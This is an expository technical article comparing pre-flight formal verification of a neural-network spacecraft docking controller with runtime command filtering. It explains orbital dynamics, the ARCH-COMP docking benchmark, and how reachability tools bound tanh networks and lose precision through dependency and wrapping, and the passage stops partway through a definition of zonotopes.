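# Proving a neural spacecraft docking controller safe before flight, compared with filtering its commands in flight

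## The docking problem and the two ways to guarantee safety

In spacecraft docking, one spacecraft approaches another in orbit and joins it, for example to deliver supplies, refuel or make repairs. Early American attempts to do this autonomously had mixed results. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2005 the DART spacecraft suffered a series of faults and collided with its target satellite. Two years later the Orbital Express experiment achieved autonomous rendezvous, capture and refuelling.

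Those missions flew conventional software. Researchers now also train neural networks to steer spacecraft, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in simulation. All the training happens on the ground, and running the finished network takes little computation, which suits the slow processors on satellites. But nobody writes the network's rules. Its behaviour depends on tens of thousands of numerical weights, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them whether the spacecraft will stay within its limits.

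Engineers can still guarantee safety in two ways. They can prove before flight that the network and the spacecraft together never break the limits, or they can leave the network unproved and correct its unsafe commands in flight. Both methods start from the same description of how the spacecraft moves.

### Motion near the chief

The passive target is the *chief*, and the active spacecraft that docks with it is the *deputy*. Engineers describe the deputy's motion in Hill's frame, a set of axes whose origin moves with the chief. The x axis points directly away from the Earth's centre, and the y axis points in the chief's direction of travel. The planar version of the problem leaves out the third axis, which is perpendicular to the orbital plane. The deputy's state is then its position (x, y) and velocity (ẋ, ẏ) relative to the chief.

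Because these axes turn once per orbit, the equations of motion contain terms that would be absent in a frame at rest. W. H. Clohessy and R. S. Wiltshire published the standard linear form in 1960:

$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + \frac{F_x}{m}$$

$$\ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{F_y}{m}$$

Here n is the orbital rate in radians per second, m is the deputy's mass, and F_x and F_y are the thrust forces along the two axes. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) uses n = 0.001027, or one orbit about every 102 minutes, and m = 12 kg.

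The term 3n²x comes from a mismatch between gravity and the centrifugal effect. If the deputy is at rest in this frame at a height x above the chief, the centrifugal effect is stronger than at the chief by n²x and the Earth's gravity is weaker by about 2n²x, so the deputy accelerates outward at 3n²x. Below the chief, x is negative and the deputy accelerates inward. There is no matching term in y because the two effects cancel when the deputy is slightly ahead of or behind the chief.

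The terms in ẋ and ẏ are Coriolis accelerations, which bend the deputy's path sideways. A deputy that moves forward drifts outward, and one that moves outward drifts backward, so a spacecraft that thrusts towards a target ahead of it ends up higher and further behind. The last term in each equation is thrust divided by mass.

At 100 m above the chief, the term 3n²x is about 0.0003 m/s². A thrust of 1 newton, the most the deputy can apply along one axis, gives 0.083 m/s², more than 250 times as much. Because the thrusters have a much larger effect than the orbital terms over a short manoeuvre, and the equations are linear, the physics is the easy part of this verification problem. The equations are still an approximation, which is good when the chief's orbit is circular and the distance between the two spacecraft is small compared with the size of the orbit.

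### The policy and the closed loop

The *policy* is the trained network that maps the deputy's measured state to thrust commands. The *closed loop* is the policy and the dynamics acting on each other at each time step.

The network does not run continuously. Once per step, which in the docking benchmark means once per second, the flight computer feeds the current state into the network and obtains a thrust. The thrusters then hold that thrust until the next step, an arrangement that control engineers call a zero-order hold. With the thrust constant, the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations have an exact solution over the step, so the state s at one sample determines the state at the next:

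$$s_{k+1} = A\,s_k + B\,\pi(s_k)$$

where π is the policy and A and B are fixed matrices that depend only on n, m and the length of the step. Everything nonlinear in the closed loop sits inside π. Sampling also leaves a gap that is easy to overlook. The deputy can be within its limits at second 5 and at second 6 and outside them in between, so a claim about all times has to cover the motion between samples as well.

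Training takes place in a simulator. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes a typical set-up in which each episode starts with the deputy at rest at a random place 100 to 150 m from the chief. The episode succeeds if the deputy comes within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. Entering that zone any faster counts as a crash. A reward function scores what happens during the episode. Mandal and colleagues use one with terms for docking or failing, breaking the speed limit, the thrust spent and the change in distance to the chief. Their training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), collects a batch of episodes and adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. It repeats this process many times.

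PPO trains a policy to increase its average reward over the episodes it samples. A policy that breaks a limit from one start in a thousand, but docks a little faster from all the others, can score better than a policy that never breaks it. In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) compared training methods in docking simulations of a small satellite. Plain PPO docked more often than the policies trained under constraints, but it had the lowest compliance with the limits of all the methods compared, and it broke the docking-speed limit twelve times as often as their own method. This is an extreme case, since their reward carried no penalty for breaking a limit. Adding a penalty would help, but it would only discourage violations, not rule them out.

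Simulating the finished policy many times is a worthwhile next check, but it can miss failures because the result depends on where the runs start. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) tested the docking network from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. Every run was safe when it started in a square region with x and y each between 70 and 120 m. When the runs started on a circle 130 m from the chief, only 95.2% of 1,000 were safe.

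Even within the region the engineer sampled, a perfect record does not prove the controller safe. A thousand clean runs support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of starts drawn in the same way lead to a violation. Because this only limits how often violations occur, a small region of unsafe states could still exist, and the runs prove nothing about any particular state that nobody has tried.

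### Reachable sets, enclosures and verdicts

To cover the untested states, a verification tool follows a whole set of states through the closed loop at once. The *initial set* contains every start that the proof must cover. The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time after starting anywhere in the initial set. Written R_k for step k, with R_0 the initial set, it obeys

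$$R_{k+1} = \{\,A\,s + B\,\pi(s) \;:\; s \in R_k\,\}$$

If the reachable sets contain no unsafe state at or between sample times, no run from any of the infinitely many states in the initial set can reach one.

The exact reachable set usually can't be computed. A neural network turns a simple box of states into a curved shape with no convenient description, and the shape is even more complicated a few steps later. Kresse and colleagues point out that the exact problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

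Tools therefore compute an *enclosure*, a simply shaped set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the system cannot reach one. A method is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and a tool that uses enclosures is sound because it never leaves out a state that the real system could reach. Extra states don't affect soundness, but they can make the proof fail, because an enclosure that is too large may overlap the unsafe states even when the true set does not. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the same problem in the bounds that tools compute on a network's outputs, which are sound but may be too loose to certify anything.

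The ARCH-COMP competition uses three verdicts, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, list for each tool and benchmark:

- *Verified*: the enclosures satisfy the property for the whole period, so every real run does too.
- *Falsified*: the tool has found a real run that violates the property.
- *Unknown*: the enclosure touches the unsafe states, but the tool has found no real violation.

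Even a falsified verdict needs care, because ordinary simulations contain rounding and integration errors. A run that appears to break a limit slightly may not break it. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, starts with random simulations, and when one violates the property, it recomputes that run with enclosures before reporting a falsification.

An unknown verdict means either that the policy is unsafe somewhere no simulation has visited, or that it is safe but the enclosure is too loose to show it. CORA's 2026 result on the docking benchmark was unknown. The simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosure grew explosively. Kresse and colleagues met the same ambiguity with a controller for a simulated car. None of its 1,000 runs was unsafe, yet their reachability analysis flagged a possible violation at the third step, and they leave open whether the cause was a rare real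 failure or a loose enclosure. An unknown verdict should therefore not count as evidence that a policy is dangerous, but it should not be dismissed just because the simulations found no unsafe run.

### Safety and liveness

A *safety* property means that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property means that something good eventually does. Mandal and colleagues define both over trajectories, the sequences of states that the closed loop passes through. Safety requires every state of every trajectory to satisfy a condition, while liveness requires every infinite trajectory to contain at least one state that satisfies it.

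For docking, the main safety property is the *speed limit*:

$$v \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n \cdot d$$

where v is the deputy's speed relative to the chief in m/s, the length of the vector (ẋ, ẏ), and d is its distance from the chief in metres, the length of (x, y). The deputy may do about 0.4 m/s at 100 m from the chief and barely more than 0.2 m/s just before contact. The limit tightens on the way in so that a fault close to the chief does less damage. There is not much slack in it, since three seconds of full thrust from rest are enough to break the limit near the chief. The liveness property is docking itself: sooner or later, the deputy enters a small region around the chief.

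A single instant of excess speed shows that a controller violates the speed limit, but no finite stretch of flight can show that it will never dock, because a deputy that has not arrived after an hour might still arrive in the next one. Proving one property also does little to prove the other, since a deputy that stops at a distance and stays there never breaks the speed limit. Arora and colleagues saw a similar result with an existing training method that cuts off future reward whenever the policy breaks a limit. On their small satellite, the resulting policy had the best compliance of the methods they report, but it entered the docking corridor in only 3.7% of episodes and never completed a docking. The constraints became active where the deputy had to go, so hovering outside earned more reward.

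Docking is easier to check when it has a deadline. Akinwande and colleagues fix a number of steps and require the deputy to reach the goal within that many steps from every starting state, which a tool can test on finitely many sets. The ARCH-COMP docking benchmark requires only that the deputy obey the speed limit for 40 seconds, so a verified result would not show whether the deputy ever docks.

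### A proof before flight

In the first approach, engineers freeze the policy network's weights after training, specify the initial set, the equations of motion, the property and the period it must cover, and then try to prove the property for every start at once. A successful proof applies only to that network in that closed loop, and the network then flies unchanged. If the engineers retrain it, even briefly, or widen the set of starts, they need a new proof. Reachable sets are one way to build such a proof. Hobbs and colleagues report that their team, with researchers at Stanford, proved that one planar docking network eventually docks the deputy from anywhere in a bounded region around the chief, without ever crashing into the chief on the way. They call this state of the art, but say it also shows the limits of current methods, which can handle only a few inputs and outputs and fairly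 simple dynamics.

### A runtime filter

The second approach treats the network as untrusted. A *runtime filter*, which aerospace engineers call run time assurance, sits between the policy and the thrusters and checks every command in flight. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) distinguishes the desired input, which comes from the policy, from the actual input, which goes to the spacecraft. The filter passes the desired input through unchanged unless it would break a limit, in which case the filter substitutes a safe command, either by using a backup controller or by altering the original as little as possible. The safety argument then concerns the filter and the spacecraft, and engineers can design the filter separately from the policy. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports that techniques for verifying new kinds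 of controller have historically arrived years to decades after the controllers themselves, and that a filter lets engineers use such controllers sooner. The filter works the same way whatever produces the commands, and Hobbs and colleagues note that a human operator could take the network's place.

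## Stating exactly what is to be proved

Before a tool can prove anything about a controller, an engineer has to specify the plant, the controller, the initial set, the property and the time horizon. The *plant* is the physical system under control, here the deputy and its equations of motion. Changing any of the five produces a different claim, which needs its own proof.

The ARCH-COMP docking benchmark is an example of a complete statement of what is to be proved. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) defines it with the values below, which Sasaki and colleagues also used in 2026.

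| Part | Docking benchmark |
|---|---|
| Plant | Planar Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, m = 12 kg, n = 0.001027 rad/s |
| Controller | Neural network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh units, sampled every 1 s |
| Initial set | x and y in [70, 106] m, ẋ and ẏ in [−0.28, 0.28] m/s |
| Property | The speed limit, v ≤ 0.2 + 2n·d |
| Time horizon | 40 s |

With X₀ for the initial set, the claim to be proved is

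$$\forall s(0) \in X_0,\ \forall t \in [0, 40]:\quad v(t) \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\,d(t)$$

where v(t) is the deputy's speed and d(t) its distance from the chief after t seconds.

### The five parts in detail

The docking benchmark assumes that the spacecraft's mass is known exactly and that no disturbance acts on it. By contrast, another benchmark in the competition, a simple model of a car, adds an unknown error of up to 0.0001 to the acceleration, and a proof has to hold for every possible value of that error.

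The controller is a specific neural network, stored as a file of numbers. JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking*, a worked script for one of the competing tools, lists its layers: four inputs, a linear layer of 4 units, two layers of 256 tanh units, another linear layer of 4 units, and two tanh outputs for the thrusts. The network has about 68,000 weights, nearly all of them between the two large layers. The linear layers scale the inputs and outputs. Because they are part of the network file, a proof also covers the scaling, and no separate scaling code has to be trusted.

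The sampling time is also part of the controller, but not every verification tool can model it. Immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, supports only networks that act continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report that it therefore runs every benchmark without the hold between samples. A proof from immrax would apply to a slightly different spacecraft, a deputy whose thrust responds instantly to its state.

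The initial set is a four-dimensional box, and it is large for this competition. The deputy can start anywhere in a square 36 m wide, while the model car starts in one 5 cm wide. The square's nearest corner is 99.0 m from the chief and its farthest is 149.9 m. But the square lies entirely above and ahead of the chief, spanning about 23 degrees of bearing and covering 3% of the area between 100 and 150 m away. A proof for this box would not cover a deputy that approaches from below or behind. The equations of motion stay the same if every sign in the state and thrust is flipped, but training does not force the network to have that symmetry, so the proof cannot be assumed to hold for the opposite box. The violations that Kresse and colleagues found from starts on a 130 m circle probably began at other bearings, since all their runs from a square containing this one were safe.

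The property also covers the motion between samples, but this adds very little difficulty. Under constant thrust the velocity changes almost linearly, so the speed between two samples rises at most a tiny amount above a straight line drawn between the two sampled speeds. The distance can fall about 1.5 cm below the corresponding line, which lowers the speed limit by 0.00003 m/s. A deputy that is within the limit at two successive samples can therefore exceed it between them, but by less than 0.0001 m/s. A sound tool must still rule out this violation.

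### From training environment to benchmark

The docking task comes from a set of simulated aerospace tasks for reinforcement learning, which Ravaioli and colleagues (2022) published in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems*. They created the set because the field had no standard tasks and many existing training environments had no safety constraints. They also intended it for work on runtime filters and neural network verification, so the docking task is a fair basis for comparing the two approaches to safety.

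In the SafeRL code library, the deputy in the planar task has fixed 1 N thrusters along ±x and ±y. The library also has a three-dimensional version, but when it was released, training on that version did not lead to successful completion of the task.

The benchmark keeps the training procedure but changes the network in two ways, which Sasaki and colleagues list, and builds the scaling into it.

The original network received position, velocity, current speed and the current speed limit as inputs. The benchmark network receives only position and velocity. No information is lost, because speed and the speed limit can be calculated from the other two, but the network now has to learn any relation between speed and distance. The change probably helps verification, since each removed input involves a square root that a tool would have to bound and keep consistent with the rest of the state. Mandal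 and colleagues removed the same two inputs from their own docking network, reasoning that a network given the speed limit is more likely to learn irregular paths.

The other change is in how thrust is limited. The original environment cut off any output beyond ±1 (*hard clipping*), while the benchmark network passes its output through a tanh function, which smoothly maps every number to between −1 and 1. A raw output of 1 becomes a thrust of 0.76 N, and no output, however large, reaches 1 N. The benchmark therefore keeps the same 1 N limit as SafeRL but avoids the sharp corners that clipping puts into the function.

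Other groups have adapted the environment in other ways. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, used a three-dimensional version to compare continuous thrust with a fixed menu of thrust levels. The versions share a name and a set of equations, but a result for one is not a result for another:

| Version | Starts | Docking zone | Network inputs |
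|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 150 m from the chief | 0.5 m radius | State, speed, speed limit |
| *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* | 100–150 m, at rest | 20 m radius | State |
| Hamilton and colleagues | 100–150 m, at up to 80% of the limit | 10 m radius | State, speed, speed limit |
| Mandal and colleagues | 5 m | 0.25 m radius in training | State |
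| ARCH-COMP benchmark | 99–150 m, up to 0.28 m/s per axis | None | State |

### Where the speed limit comes from

The 0.2 m/s in the speed limit is the highest speed at which the deputy may dock. The slope, 2n, comes from orbital mechanics. Hamilton and colleagues say only that the values were chosen for their relation to "elliptical natural motion trajectories", but the connection is easy to derive.

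With the thrusters off, the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations allow the deputy to coast around the chief on a closed ellipse, once per orbit and without using fuel:

$$x = b\sin(nt), \qquad y = 2b\cos(nt)$$

Here b is the half-width of the ellipse in the x direction. Differentiating gives velocities of nb·cos(nt) and −2nb·sin(nt). When the deputy is directly ahead of or behind the chief, it is 2b away and moves at nb, so its speed is n/2 times its distance. When it is directly above or below, it is b away and moves at 2nb, so its speed is 2n times its distance, the highest ratio anywhere on the ellipse.

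A speed limit with slope 2n therefore permits coasting on every such ellipse, however large, while a smaller slope would rule out the largest ones. The extra 0.2 m/s allows for manoeuvres.

The slope is still a design choice. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) keeps the 0.2 m/s but uses a slope of 7.5 times the orbital rate, for a deputy that inspects the chief instead of docking. At 99 m, this would allow a speed of about 0.96 m/s, more than twice the benchmark's limit.

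Small differences in how the claim is worded also matter. Hamilton and colleagues measure distance from the edge of their 10 m docking zone, not from the chief. Under their rule, a deputy 99 m from the chief may travel at up to 0.383 m/s. Some of the benchmark's starting states exceed that speed, so the claim would be false at the start.

### The tightest corner

Under the benchmark's own rule every starting state is legal, but some only just. The worst case combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, at (70, 70) m with 0.28 m/s on each axis:

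$$v = \sqrt{0.28^2 + 0.28^2} = 0.3960 \text{ m/s}$$

$$0.2 + 2n\sqrt{70^2 + 70^2} = 0.4033 \text{ m/s}$$

The margin is about 0.007 m/s. One second of full thrust changes the velocity by 0.083 m/s along each axis, more than eleven times as much. If the network fires one thruster fully in the direction of motion for one step, the speed rises to 0.459 m/s. If it fires both, the speed rises to 0.514 m/s. The limit changes by less than 0.001 m/s in the same second.

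Leaving the thrusters off is also unsafe here. If the deputy at this corner is heading for the chief, its speed hardly changes, but the speed limit falls as the distance shrinks, and the deputy exceeds it after about 11 seconds. To stay within the limit, the network has to brake, but about 0.01 N is enough, which is 1% of what a thruster can deliver.

So a competent controller should easily stay under the speed limit from this corner. Proving that it does is much harder, because the tool has to show that the network never pushes the wrong way by more than a small amount. A thrust of about 0.06 N per axis in the direction of motion uses up the whole margin in one second. If the tool's enclosure of the network's output at this corner includes such a thrust, its enclosure of the next state includes speeds above the limit, even if the network never produces that thrust. The outputs can range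 from −1 to 1 N, so the tool has to bound them to within a few percent of that range.

The corner also makes it important to encode the property accurately. Some network verifiers accept only linear constraints, and the length of a velocity vector is not linear. Mandal and colleagues, who used the same speed limit, replaced each length with the largest projection of the vector onto a set of evenly spaced directions, then rounded so that any error made the check stricter. With their 400 directions, the error is at most about 0.00002 m/s at this corner. With only eight, the rounding would inflate the speed from 0.396 to 0.429 m/s, and the tool would treat a legal starting state as a violation.

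Most of the box is less demanding. At the far corner, (106, 106) m, the limit is 0.508 m/s and the margin at top speed is 0.11 m/s. The velocity range matters more than the position. The JuliaReach script runs the benchmark with velocities of ±0.14 m/s per axis, which lowers the top starting speed to 0.198 m/s and widens the smallest margin to 0.205 m/s, 28 times the original. This smaller box has a quarter of the full box's volume, and every starting speed in it is within the limit at any distance from the chief. A verified result for the smaller box is valid, but it covers a considerably easier task.

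### What 40 seconds covers

The horizon is short compared with the time that docking takes. A deputy that obeys the limit and starts 99 m away can do at most 0.4033 m/s, so in 40 seconds it gets no more than 16.1 m closer. The true figure is a little lower, because the limit falls on the way in. If the deputy flies straight at the chief and stays exactly on the limit, its distance follows

$$d(t) = \left(d_0 + \frac{0.1}{n}\right)e^{-2nt} - \frac{0.1}{n}$$

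where d₀ is the starting distance. With d₀ = 99 m this gives 83.5 m after 40 seconds, an approach of 15.5 m. No legal path from anywhere in the initial set gets closer than that.

A proof of the benchmark property would therefore rule out a collision during the 40 seconds, but only because a deputy within the limit cannot reach the chief in that time. It would not show what happens at contact, where the limit is strictest, or whether the deputy makes any progress.

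In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), the full task is for the deputy to reach a circle 1 m across, centred on the chief, without ever breaking the speed limit. By the same formula, the fastest approach within that limit takes 339 seconds from the nearest corner of the benchmark's initial set and 451 seconds from the farthest, so the benchmark's 40 steps cover at most an eighth of that time.

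Applying the same proof again every 40 seconds would cover the rest of the flight only if every state the deputy could be in at the end of one period lay inside the initial set for the next. A deputy that starts at (70, 70) m and heads for the chief leaves that set in the first second, and the proof does not cover another period starting from where it ends up.

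## Computing the reachable set step by step

Most tools follow the initial set through the closed loop by set propagation. As *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* describes it, they start with the set of initial states and move a sequence of sets forward according to the dynamics, one short period at a time. In the docking benchmark, each period is one second, so a proof takes 40 rounds.

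### The loop

Let R̂_k be the tool's enclosure of the reachable set R_k after k seconds. It begins as the initial box, and each round has four steps:

1. Compute a set U_k that contains every thrust the policy can command from a state in R̂_k.
2. Move the plant forward by one second from all states in R̂_k under the thrusts in U_k. This gives one enclosure for the whole second and another for its end.
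3. Check the speed limit on the enclosure for the whole second. If any state in it breaks the limit, stop. The verdict is unknown unless a search finds a real violation.
4. Pass the end set on as R̂_{k+1} and return to step 1. If the check succeeds in all 40 rounds, the verdict is verified.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, present essentially this loop as the common framework of the tools they compare. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, give the short argument for why it is sound, which is an induction over the rounds:

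$$\hat R_0 = R_0, \qquad \hat R_k \supseteq R_k \;\Rightarrow\; \hat R_{k+1} \supseteq R_{k+1}$$

The first enclosure is the initial set itself, and no later round drops a state that the real system can reach.

In step 2 the thrust has to stay constant for the whole second. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) handles this by treating the thrusts as extra state variables whose rate of change is zero. This gives the set six dimensions for docking: two of position, two of velocity and two of thrust. CORA, which includes this method, moves the set forward using only the plant's equations and discards the thrust coordinates at the end of the second.

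The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations are linear, so a tool can compute this motion almost exactly. Nearly all the excess in a docking enclosure therefore comes from the bounds on the network's output, the way the tool combines U_k with R̂_k, and the shapes it uses to store the sets.

### Why tools do not compute the exact set

No algorithm can decide reachability exactly in every case for ReLU networks, a common kind of network whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*.

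Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose program can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it halts. Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that executes one line of the program. It takes the line number and the two counters as inputs and outputs their new values. The plant only returns the network's output as the next state. The closed loop therefore runs the program and reaches a chosen target set exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that solved every reachability problem would also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

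The construction needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and a single starting state. A variant with more inputs and outputs needs just one hidden layer. Therefore, neither simplifying the plant nor using a shallow network makes the general problem solvable.

But the result is about questions with no time limit. A ReLU network or a linear plant turns a polyhedron (a set with flat faces) into a finite collection of polyhedra, so with a limit of 40 steps, an algorithm could in principle work through all of them and give an exact answer. Schilling and Zimmermann show that even without a limit, an algorithm can check each number of steps in turn for a class of plants that includes linear ones. It will find any violation that exists, but may run forever if there is none.

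The exact method is impractical. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the exact output set of a ReLU network with v neurons can consist of 2^v convex pieces. A ReLU network with 512 hidden units, as many as the docking network has, could produce 2^512 pieces in the first second, which is a 155-digit number.

The docking network uses tanh units, so neither the impossibility proof nor the exact method applies to it directly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists if and only if there is an algorithm for deciding all statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Whether the second algorithm exists was an open problem when the paper appeared. This difficulty arises even for a single pass through the network, without a loop. For sigmoid units,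 which are scaled and shifted tanh units, *Verisig* (2018) shows that the problem is decidable with one hidden layer under mild assumptions. For deeper networks, it becomes decidable if every constraint is relaxed by a small amount.

None of this makes the docking claim unprovable, since a tight enough enclosure will do.

### Bounding a tanh unit

A tanh unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs tanh(z). To enclose the output, a tool first finds bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on the sum. It then replaces the curve between l and u by a straight line and an error band. Kochdumper and colleagues give one version, in which the line's slope λ is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends:

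$$\lambda = \min\left(1-\tanh^2 l,\; 1-\tanh^2 u\right)$$

$$\tanh(z) = \lambda z + c + e, \qquad |e| \le \varepsilon$$

$$c = \tfrac12\left[\tanh u + \tanh l - \lambda(u+l)\right], \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac12\left[\tanh u - \tanh l - \lambda(u-l)\right]$$

The slope of tanh is greatest at zero and decreases on both sides, so between l and u it is never less than λ, the slope of the line. The difference tanh(z) − λz therefore never decreases as z goes from l to u, so its minimum is at l and its maximum is at u. The constant c is the midpoint of these two values, and ε is half the distance between them.

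For z between 0.40 and 0.56, the formula gives λ = 0.742, c = 0.088 and ε = 0.0047. The band is 0.0093 wide, while the output varies by 0.128. For z between −2 and 2, the slope λ falls to 0.071 and ε rises to 0.82. The output ranges only over ±0.96, so the line gives almost no information about how the output depends on z.

The upper and lower lines can have different slopes. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a method that chooses a pair of lines for each neuron to suit its input interval. Between 0.40 and 0.56 the tanh curve bends downward, so the chord between its end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. With the tangent at the midpoint, the gap between the two lines is at most 0.0023, a quarter of the width of the parallel band.

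A tool can also approximate tanh with a curve. Kochdumper and colleagues fit a parabola to ten points on the tanh curve, then bound the error by evaluating the difference between the two curves at closely spaced points. Because both slopes have known limits, the difference can change by at most a known amount between neighboring points. They choose the spacing so that this amount is at most 0.001.

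Other tools use a Taylor series, which matches the function and its derivatives at the middle of the interval. Xie and Alanwar show that this works only if the interval's half-width is less than the distance from its middle to the nearest complex number at which the function becomes infinite. For tanh, the nearest such points to zero are ±iπ/2, so on an interval centred on zero the series fails once the half-width exceeds about 1.57, as it does for the interval from −2 to 2. Adding terms then makes the error larger. Xie and Alanwar replace the series with Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate the function over the whole interval and have no such limit. CORA's fitted parabolas also avoid this limit, but a parabola is a poor match for an S-shaped curve.

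### Lost dependency

The tool needs good bounds on the thrust, and it must combine them with the state in a way that preserves how the policy responds to that state.

Take a deputy that moves along one axis at a speed v between 0.20 and 0.28 m/s, and ignore the orbital terms. Suppose the policy brakes with a thrust of −tanh(2v) newtons. With a mass of 12 kg, the speed after one second is

$$v' = v - \frac{\tanh(2v)}{12}$$

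A deputy at 0.20 m/s slows to 0.168 m/s, and one at 0.28 m/s slows to 0.238 m/s. All starting speeds between these two end up between the two results, so the width of the true set shrinks from 0.080 to 0.069 m/s. It shrinks because faster deputies brake harder.

Now suppose the tool stores the speed and the thrust as two separate intervals. The thrust lies between −0.508 and −0.380 N, which changes the speed by −0.042 to −0.032 m/s. The tool must allow for every combination, including the slowest deputy braking hardest and the fastest braking least, so its enclosure runs from 0.158 to 0.248 m/s and is 0.091 m/s wide. The enclosure grew while the true set shrank, even though both intervals were exact. This is because the enclosure allows for combinations that cannot occur, such as a deputy moving at 0.28 m/s and braking with only 0.380 N.

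This *dependency error* compounds. It is easiest to follow with a linear policy that applies a thrust of −2v. The new speed is then v − v/6, and the widths change as follows:

$$\text{true width: } \left(\tfrac56\right)^{40} \approx 0.0007 \qquad\qquad \text{separate intervals: } \left(\tfrac76\right)^{40} \approx 476$$

After 40 seconds, the true set has shrunk from 0.080 m/s wide to less than 0.0001 m/s, while the enclosure is 38 m/s wide. The enclosure's upper end passes 0.40 m/s in the 15th second, when the fastest deputy in the true set is moving at 0.018 m/s. The speed limit at the nearest corner of the benchmark's initial set is roughly 0.40 m/s.

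Stronger braking makes this overestimate worse. With a thrust of −kv, the true width is multiplied by 1 − k/12 each second, while the enclosure's width is multiplied by 1 + k/12. Ignoring the dependency therefore makes a policy that corrects its speed more strongly appear less stable.

In the docking benchmark, the problem can appear in the first round. The velocity on each axis ranges from −0.28 to 0.28 m/s, so a braking policy has to push in both directions, and the thrust interval includes both. If the tanh policy above acts on both axes, separate intervals for velocity and thrust allow up to 0.322 m/s per axis after one second, or a speed of 0.456 m/s. This exceeds the speed limit of about 0.40 m/s at the nearest corner, so the verdict is unknown, even though the highest real speed is 0.336 m/s.

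The remedy is to describe the speed and the thrust with the same symbol. Write the speed as v = 0.24 + 0.04α, where α can be anything from −1 to 1. The input to the tanh function, 2v, then lies between 0.40 and 0.56, so the line from the previous section applies:

$$F = -(0.444 + 0.059\,\alpha + e), \qquad |e| \le 0.0047$$

$$v' = v + \frac{F}{12} = 0.203 + 0.035\,\alpha - \frac{e}{12}$$

The coefficient of α has fallen from 0.040 to 0.035 because the braking cancels part of the spread. The new width is 0.071 m/s, only 2% more than the true 0.069. The same method applied to the full range on both axes bounds the speed at 0.358 m/s, which is within the limit. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) bases its whole method on shared symbols of this kind, which keep the linear dependencies between the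 network and the plant.

### Wrapping

A tool can also lose precision when it stores a set. Suppose it can only store upright boxes, and the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees in each round. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide. The next round turns this larger box, and the tool boxes it again. After eight rounds the true square has made one full turn, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. It happens because each new box includes corners that lie outside the turned one, even if the tool correctly tracks how the coordinates depend on each other during the motion.

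Orbital motion causes little of this widening in docking. The Coriolis terms turn the deputy's velocity at 0.002 radians per second, which widens a box by about 0.2% per round and 9% over 40 rounds.

Boxes can add much more excess width inside the network. The second hidden layer forms weighted sums of 256 values from the first. All 256 depend on the same four state variables, but a box allows each to vary independently. Suppose the weights have equal size and random signs, and all 256 values rise and fall together. Most contributions then cancel, and the sum varies about 16 times as much as a single contribution. A box has to allow for all 256 contributions adding in the same direction, so its bound is about 16 times too wide. Wang and colleagues identify such linear maps of boxes as a main source of excess width in interval calculations.

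For a linear system, a tool can avoid wrapping by computing every set directly from the initial set instead of from the previous box. But the policy makes the closed loop nonlinear. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* that no algorithm for nonlinear systems yet completely avoids wrapping.

### What each set representation keeps

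How much an enclosure grows therefore depends largely on how the tool represents its sets. A box needs the least storage, eight numbers for the four docking variables, but it cannot represent relations between them.

A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of vectors called generators, each with its own factor:

$$\left\{\, c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_p g_p \;:\; \alpha_i \in [-1, 1] \,\right\}$$

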